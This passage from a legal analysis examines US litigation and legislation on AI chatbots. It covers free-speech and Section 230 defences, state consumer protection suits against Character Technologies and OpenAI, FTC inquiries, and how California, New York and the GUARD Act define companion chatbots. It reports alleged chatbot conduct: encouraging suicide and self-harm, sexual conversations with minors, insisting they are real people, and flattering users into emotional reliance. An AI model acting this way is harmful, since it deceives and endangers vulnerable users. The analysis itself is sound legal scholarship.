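Garcia's fallback argument was that even if the outputs were speech, the First Amendment would not protect outputs this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). But harm alone doesn't remove protection. The exceptions are narrow, and in *Brown* the Supreme Court refused to add one for violent material sold to children. The incitement exception covers speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, so it doesn't easily cover encouraging suicide, which is generally not a crime. States have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors, which would help with the sexual conversations Garcia complained of, but not with the message that came just before her son's death.

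Her other approach was to challenge the app's design. Goldman considers the distinction between design and ideas "illusory", because designing an app is a form of expression. The judge in *Angelilli* was also unpersuaded by the argument that the companies could have fixed their games without changing any content. He compared requiring such a fix to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

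The comparison works well for a character's tone or its habit of ending each message with a question, but poorly for a button that reports abuse, which conveys no message. Goldman's own example was age checks. He argued that an app can't be defective for lacking one because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them online. His argument is much weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld such requirements for pornography sites, a month after the Garcia order.

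### One reply pleaded as speech, design and warning

Suppose Luis, the 16-year-old with the role-play app, writes that he would rather not be alive, and his character answers that they could finally be together. Luis harms himself that night, and his parents sue.

If plaintiffs sue over a sentence the chatbot wrote, the free-speech defence is at its strongest. The company will say that a novelist could have written the same line. The plaintiffs are asking a court to punish words because of their effect on a reader, so they need either an exception to the First Amendment or a judge who accepts that chatbot output isn't speech.

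If the parents sue over the design, they have to identify something the company built or failed to build. They might say that the app could not recognise talk of suicide, step out of the role-play and show a crisis line. Their evidence would be the company's tests and its competitors' safeguards, and the sentence would only illustrate the defect. The company can object that this is still a rule about content, since the safeguard responds to what Luis wrote and interrupts what the character would have said. That is partly right, but the parents can weaken the objection by asking for a notice that appears outside the story, in the company's own name, and doesn't change the character's views.

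In a failure-to-warn claim, the parents would argue that the company knew its characters sometimes encouraged self-harm in long conversations and should have told them. The claim would not challenge the sentence itself. A duty to warn compels speech, but courts more readily accept rules that require sellers to disclose plain facts about what they sell. Causation would be hard to prove, because Luis might have clicked past any warning, and his parents, who never opened the app, might not have seen it. Goldman raised the same problem about the mother's claim in Garcia.

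Careful lawyers would plead all three claims. The design claim probably gives Luis's parents the best balance, because a warning might not have reached anyone and a claim based only on the sentence would risk dismissal.

### The Florida State University suit

The speech defence has also come up in a case where the chatbot's user allegedly harmed other people. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) lists her claims as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the complaint says that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the area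 around the student union was busiest. It also says OpenAI should have built in guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT had only given factual information already widely available online, according to SFist's *Widow Sues ChatGPT for Aiding Gunman in Florida State Mass University Shooting* (2026). Reason agreed and added that the questions weren't obviously murderous. In court, OpenAI denied that the harm was foreseeable and that it had any duty to warn, Law360 reported. Joshi replied that the company couldn't use the First Amendment to shield its *conduct*. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. In August, Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026) reported that a survivor had filed a second federal suit, against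 OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

Joshi's word "conduct" is important because the First Amendment is a weak defence to her claim about the missing guardrail, which has little to do with what ChatGPT told Ikner. OpenAI could have let ChatGPT answer every question and still had a system that detected the pattern and alerted a person. The defence is stronger for the answers themselves. When a campus building is busy is an ordinary fact that a student might want for innocent reasons, and a court that punished OpenAI because ChatGPT stated it would threaten publishers of maps and guidebooks too. Against the guardrail claim, OpenAI has better arguments about foreseeability and duty, since American law seldom makes one person responsible for a stranger's crime, and a system that reports suspicious users to the police would inevitably report many innocent ones.

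### Section 230 and text that the company's own model wrote

Section 230 protects online services by statute, so Congress could change it. To use its main provision, a company has to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that *somebody else* provided that information. FIRE's brief recounts how courts came to read this broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service can't be held liable for deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter other people's content, even if it knows the content is unlawful. Hundreds of courts adopted this reasoning.

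A chatbot company clearly provides an interactive computer service, and a suit over a harmful reply arguably treats it as a speaker. But the company has trouble meeting the last requirement, that the information come from someone else. The statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and the company's own model composed the reply.

The company can point out that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user supplied the prompt. But learning from millions of documents is different from passing one of them on, and telling his character how he felt didn't mean Luis wrote its answer. The statute might still apply to parts of some replies. If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a forum post about methods of self-harm, the forum's user provided the quotation, but the chatbot generated the encouraging comment beneath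 it. Character.AI's users also wrote many of the character descriptions, which makes them providers of those descriptions but not of everything the characters later said.

Section 230 is also hard to reconcile with the free-speech defence. The more a company insists that its chatbot's replies express its own choices, the harder it becomes to say that someone else provided them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court ruled against the platform, reasoning that if a recommendation algorithm's output is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggested, then Section 230 doesn't protect it. This gives companies a further reason to base their free-speech defence on listeners' rights, as Character Technologies did, and to say as little as possible about who is speaking.

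As of October 2025, no court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. It isn't among the main arguments that Calvert found in the Garcia motion, and Conway's order doesn't rule on it. OpenAI defeated a defamation suit in Georgia in May 2025, but under ordinary defamation law. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but his remark wasn't a ruling, and the Court resolved the case on other grounds.

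### Challenges to chatbot statutes

As of early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion chatbot statute on free-speech grounds. A suit would not be surprising, because FIRE has campaigned against chatbot bills, arguing that they infringe the rights of developers and users.

The nearest case about AI output concerns images. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear undressed, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, condemned the apps but considered the ban far too broad. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. He then refused to block the law because the balance of equities weighed heavily in the state's favour, as Law360 reported in *Musk's XAI Can't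 Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. In weighing the equities, a court compares the harm of blocking a law while the case continues with the harm of leaving it in force, so the finding doesn't establish that the ban is constitutional.

Challenges to social media laws give a better idea of which chatbot duties are at risk. In its complaint against Minnesota's warning labels, the trade group NetChoice (2026) notes that a court has blocked a similar requirement in Colorado, though Colorado has appealed. NetChoice also sued New York over its labels on November 13, 2026 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A notice that a chatbot is an AI should be easier to defend than these labels because it is true and undisputed. California's required statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is more vulnerable to challenge because it is closer to an official opinion about the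 product.

Courts are divided on age checks. *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Nebraska blocked age verification and parental consent requirements for social media in June 2026. In *netchoice*, Masnick and Gellis write with dismay that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio on its law restricting minors.

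A California ruling of August 2026 may help states that want to regulate flattery by chatbots. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judge refused to block limits on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user types is also a mirror in a sense, but a state could not rely on the comparison for long, because a feed only arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes new sentences with their own meaning.

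A company that sued would also have to decide how much of a statute to challenge. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which favours regulation, notes that the Supreme Court in *Moody* criticised the plaintiffs for challenging whole laws instead of particular applications of them. A challenge to a single duty is easier to win but leaves the others in force. The Nebraska judge who blocked the age checks kept the requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account.

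## How consumer protection law uses what companies say about their chatbots

The First Amendment may protect much of what a chatbot writes, but it doesn't protect misleading advertising. Section 230 also gives a company little protection for its advertisements, because the company wrote them itself. This makes consumer protection law attractive to enforcers, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general. They can compare what a company told the public about its chatbot with what the company knew and how the chatbot behaved.

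Consumer protection laws also avoid the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because they apply to both. Florida's statute covers the advertising or supply of "any good or service, or any property, whether tangible or intangible". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI could therefore refer to "the services of their ChatGPT product" without weakening its consumer protection claims. Florida argues that the statute also covers free accounts, because their users supply valuable data instead of money.

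Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies goes further than Florida's in avoiding the question of whether a chatbot is a product. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses the language of product liability, calling the Character.AI app "defective and unreasonably dangerous", but its five claims all concern consumer protection, privacy or unjust enrichment. A ruling that the app is a service would therefore not defeat any of them. Florida added two strict liability claims, which depend on the court accepting that ChatGPT is a product.

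### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
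3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also doesn't have to prove that the company's conduct harmed a particular person, as a family suing over a death would.

A practice can be unfair even if every statement about it is true. In 1994, Congress defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has traditionally said that emotional distress alone isn't usually a substantial injury, but that a risk to health or safety can be.

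State laws often resemble the federal one but can be broader. Florida's test for deception is almost the same, but it also requires that the practice work to the consumer's detriment. For unfairness, the Florida Attorney General cites both a version of the federal test and an older test, which covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious". Florida also bans unconscionable practices. Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" to mean unconscionable.

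Florida also treats a breach of certain other consumer laws as a breach of its own consumer protection law. Its lawyers use this rule to invoke COPPA, the federal law that requires parental consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from children under 13, but they say they are not suing under COPPA itself. Both states say they are making no federal claims, which helps them keep their cases in state court.

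### Two ways to advertise Dana's assistant

Suppose the company behind Dana's homework assistant advertises it to parents as a safe study partner for teenagers, and her mother buys a subscription because of that claim. As before, Dana comes to confide in the assistant, and it gives her no crisis referral.

Whether the advertisement was deceptive depends on what a reasonable parent would take "safe" to mean. It could well mean that the company has dealt with the obvious dangers, such as a teenager mentioning suicide, but it can't mean that nothing bad will ever happen. The case would be much stronger if the company's own data showed that many young users started with homework and came to confide in the assistant every night, because the company would then have withheld something parents would want to know. If the company had looked for this pattern and not found it, and had tested the assistant's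 replies to suicidal users, the same conversation would be much weaker evidence of deception.

Now suppose the company sells the same assistant as a caring friend who is always there. Dana's attachment to it would then be what the company had promised, so any deception would have to be about what the assistant is or what it would do for her. She knows she is typing to a computer program, so the word "friend" alone probably wouldn't mislead her. But she could be misled if the assistant told her it was a real person, or if the advertisement implied that the assistant would get help in an emergency. Either belief could affect how much she relied on it.

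An unfairness claim would be the same under both slogans. The practice would be offering teenagers a chatbot without any crisis referral, and the injury would be a greater risk of suicide. Neither Dana nor her parents could easily have avoided a gap they didn't know about. The company would point to the assistant's benefits, but a court should compare it with the same assistant plus a crisis referral, which would explain chemistry just as well. Florida makes this part of its case harder than necessary by alleging that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefits of using it. Pointing to millions of satisfied users is a good answer to that allegation, but it wouldn't be a good answer to a complaint about one missing safeguard.

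A company could avoid both kinds of deception by describing its chatbot accurately. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to make sure that chatbots of all kinds do what their makers claim, and that users aren't misled about the chatbots' limits or whether a human is involved. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to doing this by acknowledging that people use their assistants for emotional support, although the assistants weren't designed for it. Such a statement makes deception harder to prove, but it also shows that the company knew about the use, which would help a plaintiff claiming unfairness or failure to warn.

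### From an FTC study to subpoenas

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions (FTC, 2025). It asked how they make money from users' engagement, approve characters and test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents, in advertising and disclosures, about the intended audience and the risks. According to PPC Land, the companies had 45 days to answer, and the FTC's formal resolution referred to "Companion Products or Services".

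The FTC's inquiry included general-purpose assistants because it asked about chatbots "when acting as companions", whatever their makers call them. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so it accused nobody of breaking the law and sought no remedy. The companies' answers could still matter later, for example if a company's test results contradicted its advice to parents.

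In 2026 the FTC began an investigation that could lead to charges. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but doesn't establish wrongdoing. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the 2025 study, and both companies are best known for general-purpose assistants.

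### Kentucky v. Character Technologies

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the case the first state action against an AI chatbot. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

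The state's main evidence of deception is a series of public statements. Shazeer said in January 2023 that the app would be "super super helpful" to lonely or depressed people. A year later, the company stated on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". In October 2025, its chief executive spoke of the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment.

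The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the chatbots encouraged suicide, eating disorders and drug use, had sexual conversations with minors and assured users that they were real. Some of the examples are blacked out in the public version of the complaint. According to the state, the company never disclosed these risks or revealed that its age checks and parental controls were ineffective, even though it had data about the dangers and the public and government did not.

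Kentucky wants restitution, the company's profits from the alleged practices, up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, and an order stopping the practices. According to LegalReader, a company spokesperson told the Kentucky Lantern that the company was reviewing the allegations and that users' safety was its highest priority. The spokesperson also said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for American users under 18. Kentucky responds that children can still get in with a false birth date and that the company could reverse this voluntary change at any time.

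Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy before any reported judgment in the case. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a state's action to enforce its consumer protection laws. Kentucky can probably still seek an injunction against the company, though it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy court. Kentucky also sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally, and the company's bankruptcy does not protect them in the same way.

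### Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive on June 1, 2026. He begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and his full response to it is "Not so."

Much of Florida's case against OpenAI contrasts how the company promoted ChatGPT with what Florida says are the product's limits. OpenAI wrote on LinkedIn that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida says that the free version doesn't check users' ages and that parents receive alerts only in limited situations, and only if they have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI also ran advertisements in which ChatGPT helped run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket. Florida alleges that the advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

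Florida also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented its safety testing. According to the state, the company cut months of tests on GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google's competing model, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The state is suing Altman as an individual partly because of this allegation.

Florida makes the more unusual claim that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics by using emotional language and the word "I". It argues that this encourages users, especially young ones, to trust the chatbot and share more. The claim is weak where it depends on pronouns, since a satnav could say "I have found a faster route" and nobody would think it was human. It is stronger where a chatbot expresses affection or calls itself a friend, and strongest where it insists that it is a real person, as the characters in Garcia allegedly did.

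Florida is seeking damages, civil penalties and a court order to stop OpenAI from making further misrepresentations and from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The maximum penalty in Florida is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 such accounts as one wilful violation each, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $40 million at Kentucky's rate of $2,000 per violation.

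In Florida, a violation is wilful if the company knew or *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state therefore cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Using such reports as evidence could discourage companies from publishing them. But few parents read technical reports, and a company that warns researchers about a danger while telling families that its chatbot is safe has to explain the inconsistency.

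WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The case was apparently still undecided in September, when Calvert (2026) wrote in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that it deserved attention "win or lose".

### Other states and settlements

In August 2025, Texas's attorney general accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental health claims, according to a news report that Kentucky cites. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026). That suit, however, relies on the rules against practising medicine without a licence.

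The settlements so far offer only indirect guidance on companion chatbots. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the system's accuracy. In 2026 Meta reached what Calvert called a "massive" settlement with state attorneys general over alleged harms to minors, but its main disputes with the states have been about social media.

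### What enforcers would have to prove

Pieces made a checkable claim, but many statements about chatbots are much vaguer. Courts usually excuse vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people don't rely on it. Altman's remark about having experts in your pocket might qualify. So might the Character.AI executive's remark about the safest platform on the planet, which was also phrased as a goal. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to challenge because it describes how the product's settings work, although OpenAI can point out that "helps" promises less than "keeps".

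A statement can be specific and false but still not be material. Florida alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term dangers of AI and gave it only 1% or 2%. Breaking that promise would be serious, but few parents would probably choose a homework assistant because of the promise. A claim that the assistant is safe for teenagers is far more likely to affect their choice, and the FTC generally presumes that a company's express claims are material.

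Companies will also rely on disclaimers. ChatGPT's chat window has long carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which weakens Florida's complaint about the farm and tamale advertisements. Disclaimers are less useful when the chatbot contradicts them. Character Technologies told users that its characters weren't real people and made the notice more prominent in December 2024, but Kentucky alleges that characters kept claiming to be real. If Luis's character tells him every evening that she is real, small print above the conversation may not change what he believes. Courts and the FTC look at the overall impression, so a disclaimer has to be clear enough to correct the misleading claim.

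Even a successful case usually comes after the harm. Kentucky sued Character Technologies almost two years after Sewell Setzer died, and after the company had announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice under its basic statute. It normally has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Civil penalties go to the government, so a family that wants compensation may still need its own lawsuit.

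### Making policy by lawsuit

Critics of these suits can object that attorneys general are making policy that legislatures haven't approved. Florida's list of unfair practices includes offering ChatGPT without age verification or parental consent. If the state won an order requiring both, one judge would have decided how millions of people use a general-purpose assistant, without hearings or a vote. A company can't easily comply in advance with a standard such as "immoral" or "unscrupulous", and it may settle to avoid the risk of very large penalties. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares Florida's suit with the states' 1990s litigation against tobacco companies, which ended in settlements that changed how the companies marketed and sold cigarettes.

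The attorneys general can reasonably reply that legislatures wrote these statutes broadly on purpose, because they couldn't list every future way of misleading people. Courts must interpret Florida's statute liberally. Kentucky's attorney general and 53 others also asked Congress in 2023 to address the dangers that AI posed to children, well before Kentucky sued. The suits also don't prevent legislation. Calvert thinks Florida's complaint will probably give other plaintiffs a model to follow and lawmakers ideas about what they might ban.

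The objection is much stronger against unfairness claims than against deception claims. If a court orders OpenAI to stop saying that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, OpenAI can change either the chatbot or the advertisement. An order to verify every user's age removes that choice and also affects adults who were never misled. Legislatures are better placed to make that kind of rule because they can decide in advance which chatbots it covers.

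## How US statutes define a companion chatbot

A law with special rules for companion chatbots has to define them clearly enough for a company to know whether it sells one. American legislators have written many definitions in a short time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. In an earlier count of 98 bills, the Forum found that roughly half dealt specifically with companions, and that Democrats and Republicans had introduced similar numbers.

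*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts definitions of a companion chatbot into three models. A capability-based definition, such as the one in California's SB 243, covers a chatbot based on what it can do, regardless of how the company markets it. A behaviour-based definition, such as New York's, covers a chatbot based on what it does in conversation. An intent-based definition, such as the one in the original version of the GUARD Act, a federal bill, covers a chatbot based on what its developer designed or marketed it to do. These labels help sort bills, but real definitions mix the models, and a word such as "only" or "and" can affect which chatbots are covered more than the choice of model does.

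### California: what a chatbot is capable of

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also mentions anthropomorphic (human-like) features and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

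Almost any chatbot built on a large language model gives adaptive, human-like responses, so most disputes will be about social needs, which the statute doesn't define. These presumably include company and encouragement, but a lonely person can get a little of both from nearly any program that answers politely.

The words "including by" are also ambiguous. They introduce the human-like features and the lasting relationship, which a court could treat either as requirements or as examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs. A chatbot that forgets every conversation is probably not a companion if these are requirements, but it might be if they are examples.

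Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, take the stricter view that a chatbot must be able to recall past interactions to meet the definition. They still expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it doesn't require a chatbot to be designed for companionship.

SB 243 has three exclusions:

- Business tools. The bot must be one that people use *only* for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. OpenAI could call ChatGPT a productivity tool, but plenty of people use it for other things.
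- Video game characters. The character must stick to the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything else.
- Stand-alone voice assistants. The device must not sustain a relationship or produce replies that are likely to elicit an emotional response. A smart speaker that sets timers qualifies, but a newer one that remembers its owner's bad week may not.

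### New York: what a chatbot does

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The law also specifies how the system must simulate that relationship, so intent alone doesn't decide whether a chatbot is covered. In Gluck and Fryc's summary, a chatbot is an AI companion only if it does all three of these things: retain information from earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal topics.

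The requirement about unprompted questions is the hardest to apply. Suppose Dana, the 16-year-old with the homework assistant, mentions her parents' separation and the assistant asks how she feels about it. She raised the subject but didn't ask for the question. If that question counts as unprompted, many chatbots meet the requirement, since polite questions like this are common. Far fewer would meet it if the law covers only questions about subjects the user hasn't raised, such as "You were quiet yesterday, are you still upset?"

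New York's law also arguably wouldn't apply to a chatbot trained never to ask about feelings, even if it remembered everything, called the user darling and said it had missed him. Gluck and Fryc note that bills in Virginia and Tennessee are based on New York's model but don't require the questions to be about emotions. That closes the loophole but risks covering ordinary assistants, because one that offers to draw up a revision timetable has also asked an unprompted question.

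New York's definition excludes customer service systems, tools for efficiency or research, and systems that businesses use internally. The efficiency exclusion gives the maker of a general-purpose assistant a better argument for being exempt than it has in California, because the exclusion depends on what the company mainly designed and marketed the system to do, not on how else people use it.

### The GUARD Act: from intent to behaviour

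Senator Josh Hawley's bill originally defined an AI companion by whether its developer had designed or marketed it to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships. A test based on intent lets a company know in advance whether the law applies to its chatbot, but it also gives the company a reason to describe the chatbot in ways that avoid the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they didn't design their assistants for emotional support. Those statements could help keep an assistant like Dana's outside such a law, whatever she used it for.

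The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), Hawley's substitute text, drops that test. The chatbot must now simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", and it must do so in at least one of these ways:

- It persistently gives responses "suggesting affection or attachment directed toward the user".
- It engages in interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user".
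- It has a persistent identity, persona or character *and* holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The clause about emotional disclosures is by far the broadest, because it depends partly on what the *user* does. Dana's assistant might have had no persona and never expressed affection, but she told it about her parents and it answered sympathetically. The company could reasonably argue that a few kind sentences don't simulate an emotional interaction, but the text gives a court little help in deciding.

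The definition also applies to the chatbot as a whole, not to particular conversations. If Dana's conversations make her assistant an AI companion, the same assistant is also an AI companion for an accountant who only asks it about spreadsheets.

A program must first be an "artificial intelligence chatbot", which the bill defines as one that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that aren't fully predetermined. The definition excludes programs that can give only contextualised replies and can't respond outside a narrow, specified purpose.

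### Five chatbots under three laws

The table applies the three definitions to five invented systems. Dana uses the assistant, and her friend Luis uses the role-play app. The tutor, Professor Ada, has a cartoon face and remembers which algebra problems each pupil got wrong. The game character is a blacksmith in a fantasy village. A bank uses the customer-service bot and has trained it to apologise warmly.

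| System | California's SB 243 | New York's law | GUARD Act substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play app | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain |
| Tutor with a named persona | Uncertain | Probably not covered | Not covered if it can only tutor |
| Game character | Not covered if it can only discuss the game | Probably not covered | Not covered if it can only discuss the game |
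| Empathetic customer-service bot | Not covered if customer service is its only use | Not covered if customer service is its only use | Probably not covered |

Luis's app easily meets the definitions in California and the GUARD Act, since the character remembers him, uses a pet name and plainly presents herself as fictional. New York's definition is slightly harder to apply. When she asks where he has been, a company lawyer could argue that the question is about his whereabouts, not his emotions. That argument would probably fail, because an affectionate character will usually ask about his emotions too before long.

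Dana's assistant can remember her and comfort her, so it probably meets California's definition, and it has too many uses to qualify as a business tool. SB 243 therefore probably required its maker to have a protocol for referring her to a crisis service. The assistant probably falls outside New York's definition, because it seldom asks about feelings unless she raises them first and the company sells it mainly as a tool for getting work done. That could change if the company starts advertising it as someone to talk to, or if an update makes it ask about her mood each evening.

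Professor Ada has a human-like persona and a memory, but remembering a pupil's trouble with fractions isn't much of a relationship. Whether California's SB 243 covers her depends mainly on how she replies when a pupil says he has no friends. She is hardly capable of meeting a social need if she always sends him back to his algebra, but she probably is if she talks it over with him for half an hour, and the law has no exclusion for tutors. Under the GUARD Act, a tutor that can't discuss anything outside its subject isn't an AI chatbot. One that can would come close to meeting the clause on personas, although "tutor" isn't obviously a fictional character or a social entity.

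A video game blacksmith who talks only about swords is easy to classify. But California's exclusion for games requires that he *cannot* discuss self-harm, and developers can rarely guarantee that a language model will never discuss a topic. If a persistent player gets him to talk about suicide, the exclusion may no longer apply, though he would still have to meet the main definition to count as a companion chatbot. New York has no exclusion for games, but this character probably falls outside its definition because he asks nothing about the player's own life. A game built around romance would be harder to classify under any of these statutes, particularly if its characters remember the player and ask about his day.

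A bank's bot doesn't count as a companion chatbot if it sticks to banking. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bots both answer customers' questions and chat more generally, and that many bills don't say whether a bot's primary purpose determines how it is classified. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that the hotel hopes guests will like enough to keep talking to. A company that wants customers to keep chatting will find it harder to argue that it uses the bot only for customer service.

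The original GUARD Act would have treated most of the five more predictably. Luis's app would have counted as a companion because its purpose is to simulate relationships. The bank's bot, the blacksmith and Dana's assistant probably wouldn't have counted. This definition would have been the most predictable for the companies, but it wouldn't have helped Dana.

### What California added in September 2026

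SB 243 required relatively little of companies, so the breadth of its definition didn't matter much. Adding a crisis referral to a homework assistant takes almost no effort and might help any user. California has since imposed much heavier duties on companies whose chatbots meet the same definition.

California's legislators had tried a stricter approach in 2025. Their bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). They abandoned the measure after other campaigners criticised its content and the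 attempt to bypass the legislature.

SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, drew on that measure. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, along with a dozen other bills on children's online safety, and that OpenAI supported it.

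The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires every operator of a companion chatbot either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children out has few other duties under the law. One that lets them in must, from July 2027, assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must also apply default settings that only a parent can change:

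- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into later ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour, and the child's total time is at most two hours a day.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from behaving in certain ways towards a child, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human or conscious, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively, claiming a special understanding of the child and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Adam's Law therefore combines two of Gluck and Fryc's models, covering chatbots based on their capabilities and then restricting their behaviour.

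This combination would help both teenagers. Luis's app could not legally let his character flirt with him. Dana's assistant could keep teaching her chemistry and remember her educational preferences, but by default it couldn't use her midnight conversations from December to shape those in January, so it would lose most of the memory that made it feel like a confidant. Because she is 16, she could still reopen an old conversation, as long as the company didn't use it to build a lasting profile of her.

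Under the law as enacted, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator must also notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Several news and official summaries have described these duties too broadly. Lecher, for example, reported that an operator must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

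The dates also appear to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors, which were to tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The replacement duties don't apply until July. Until then, California's companion statutes will in some ways protect children less than they did in 2026, although the crisis protocol continues throughout and other laws may cover some of the same conduct.

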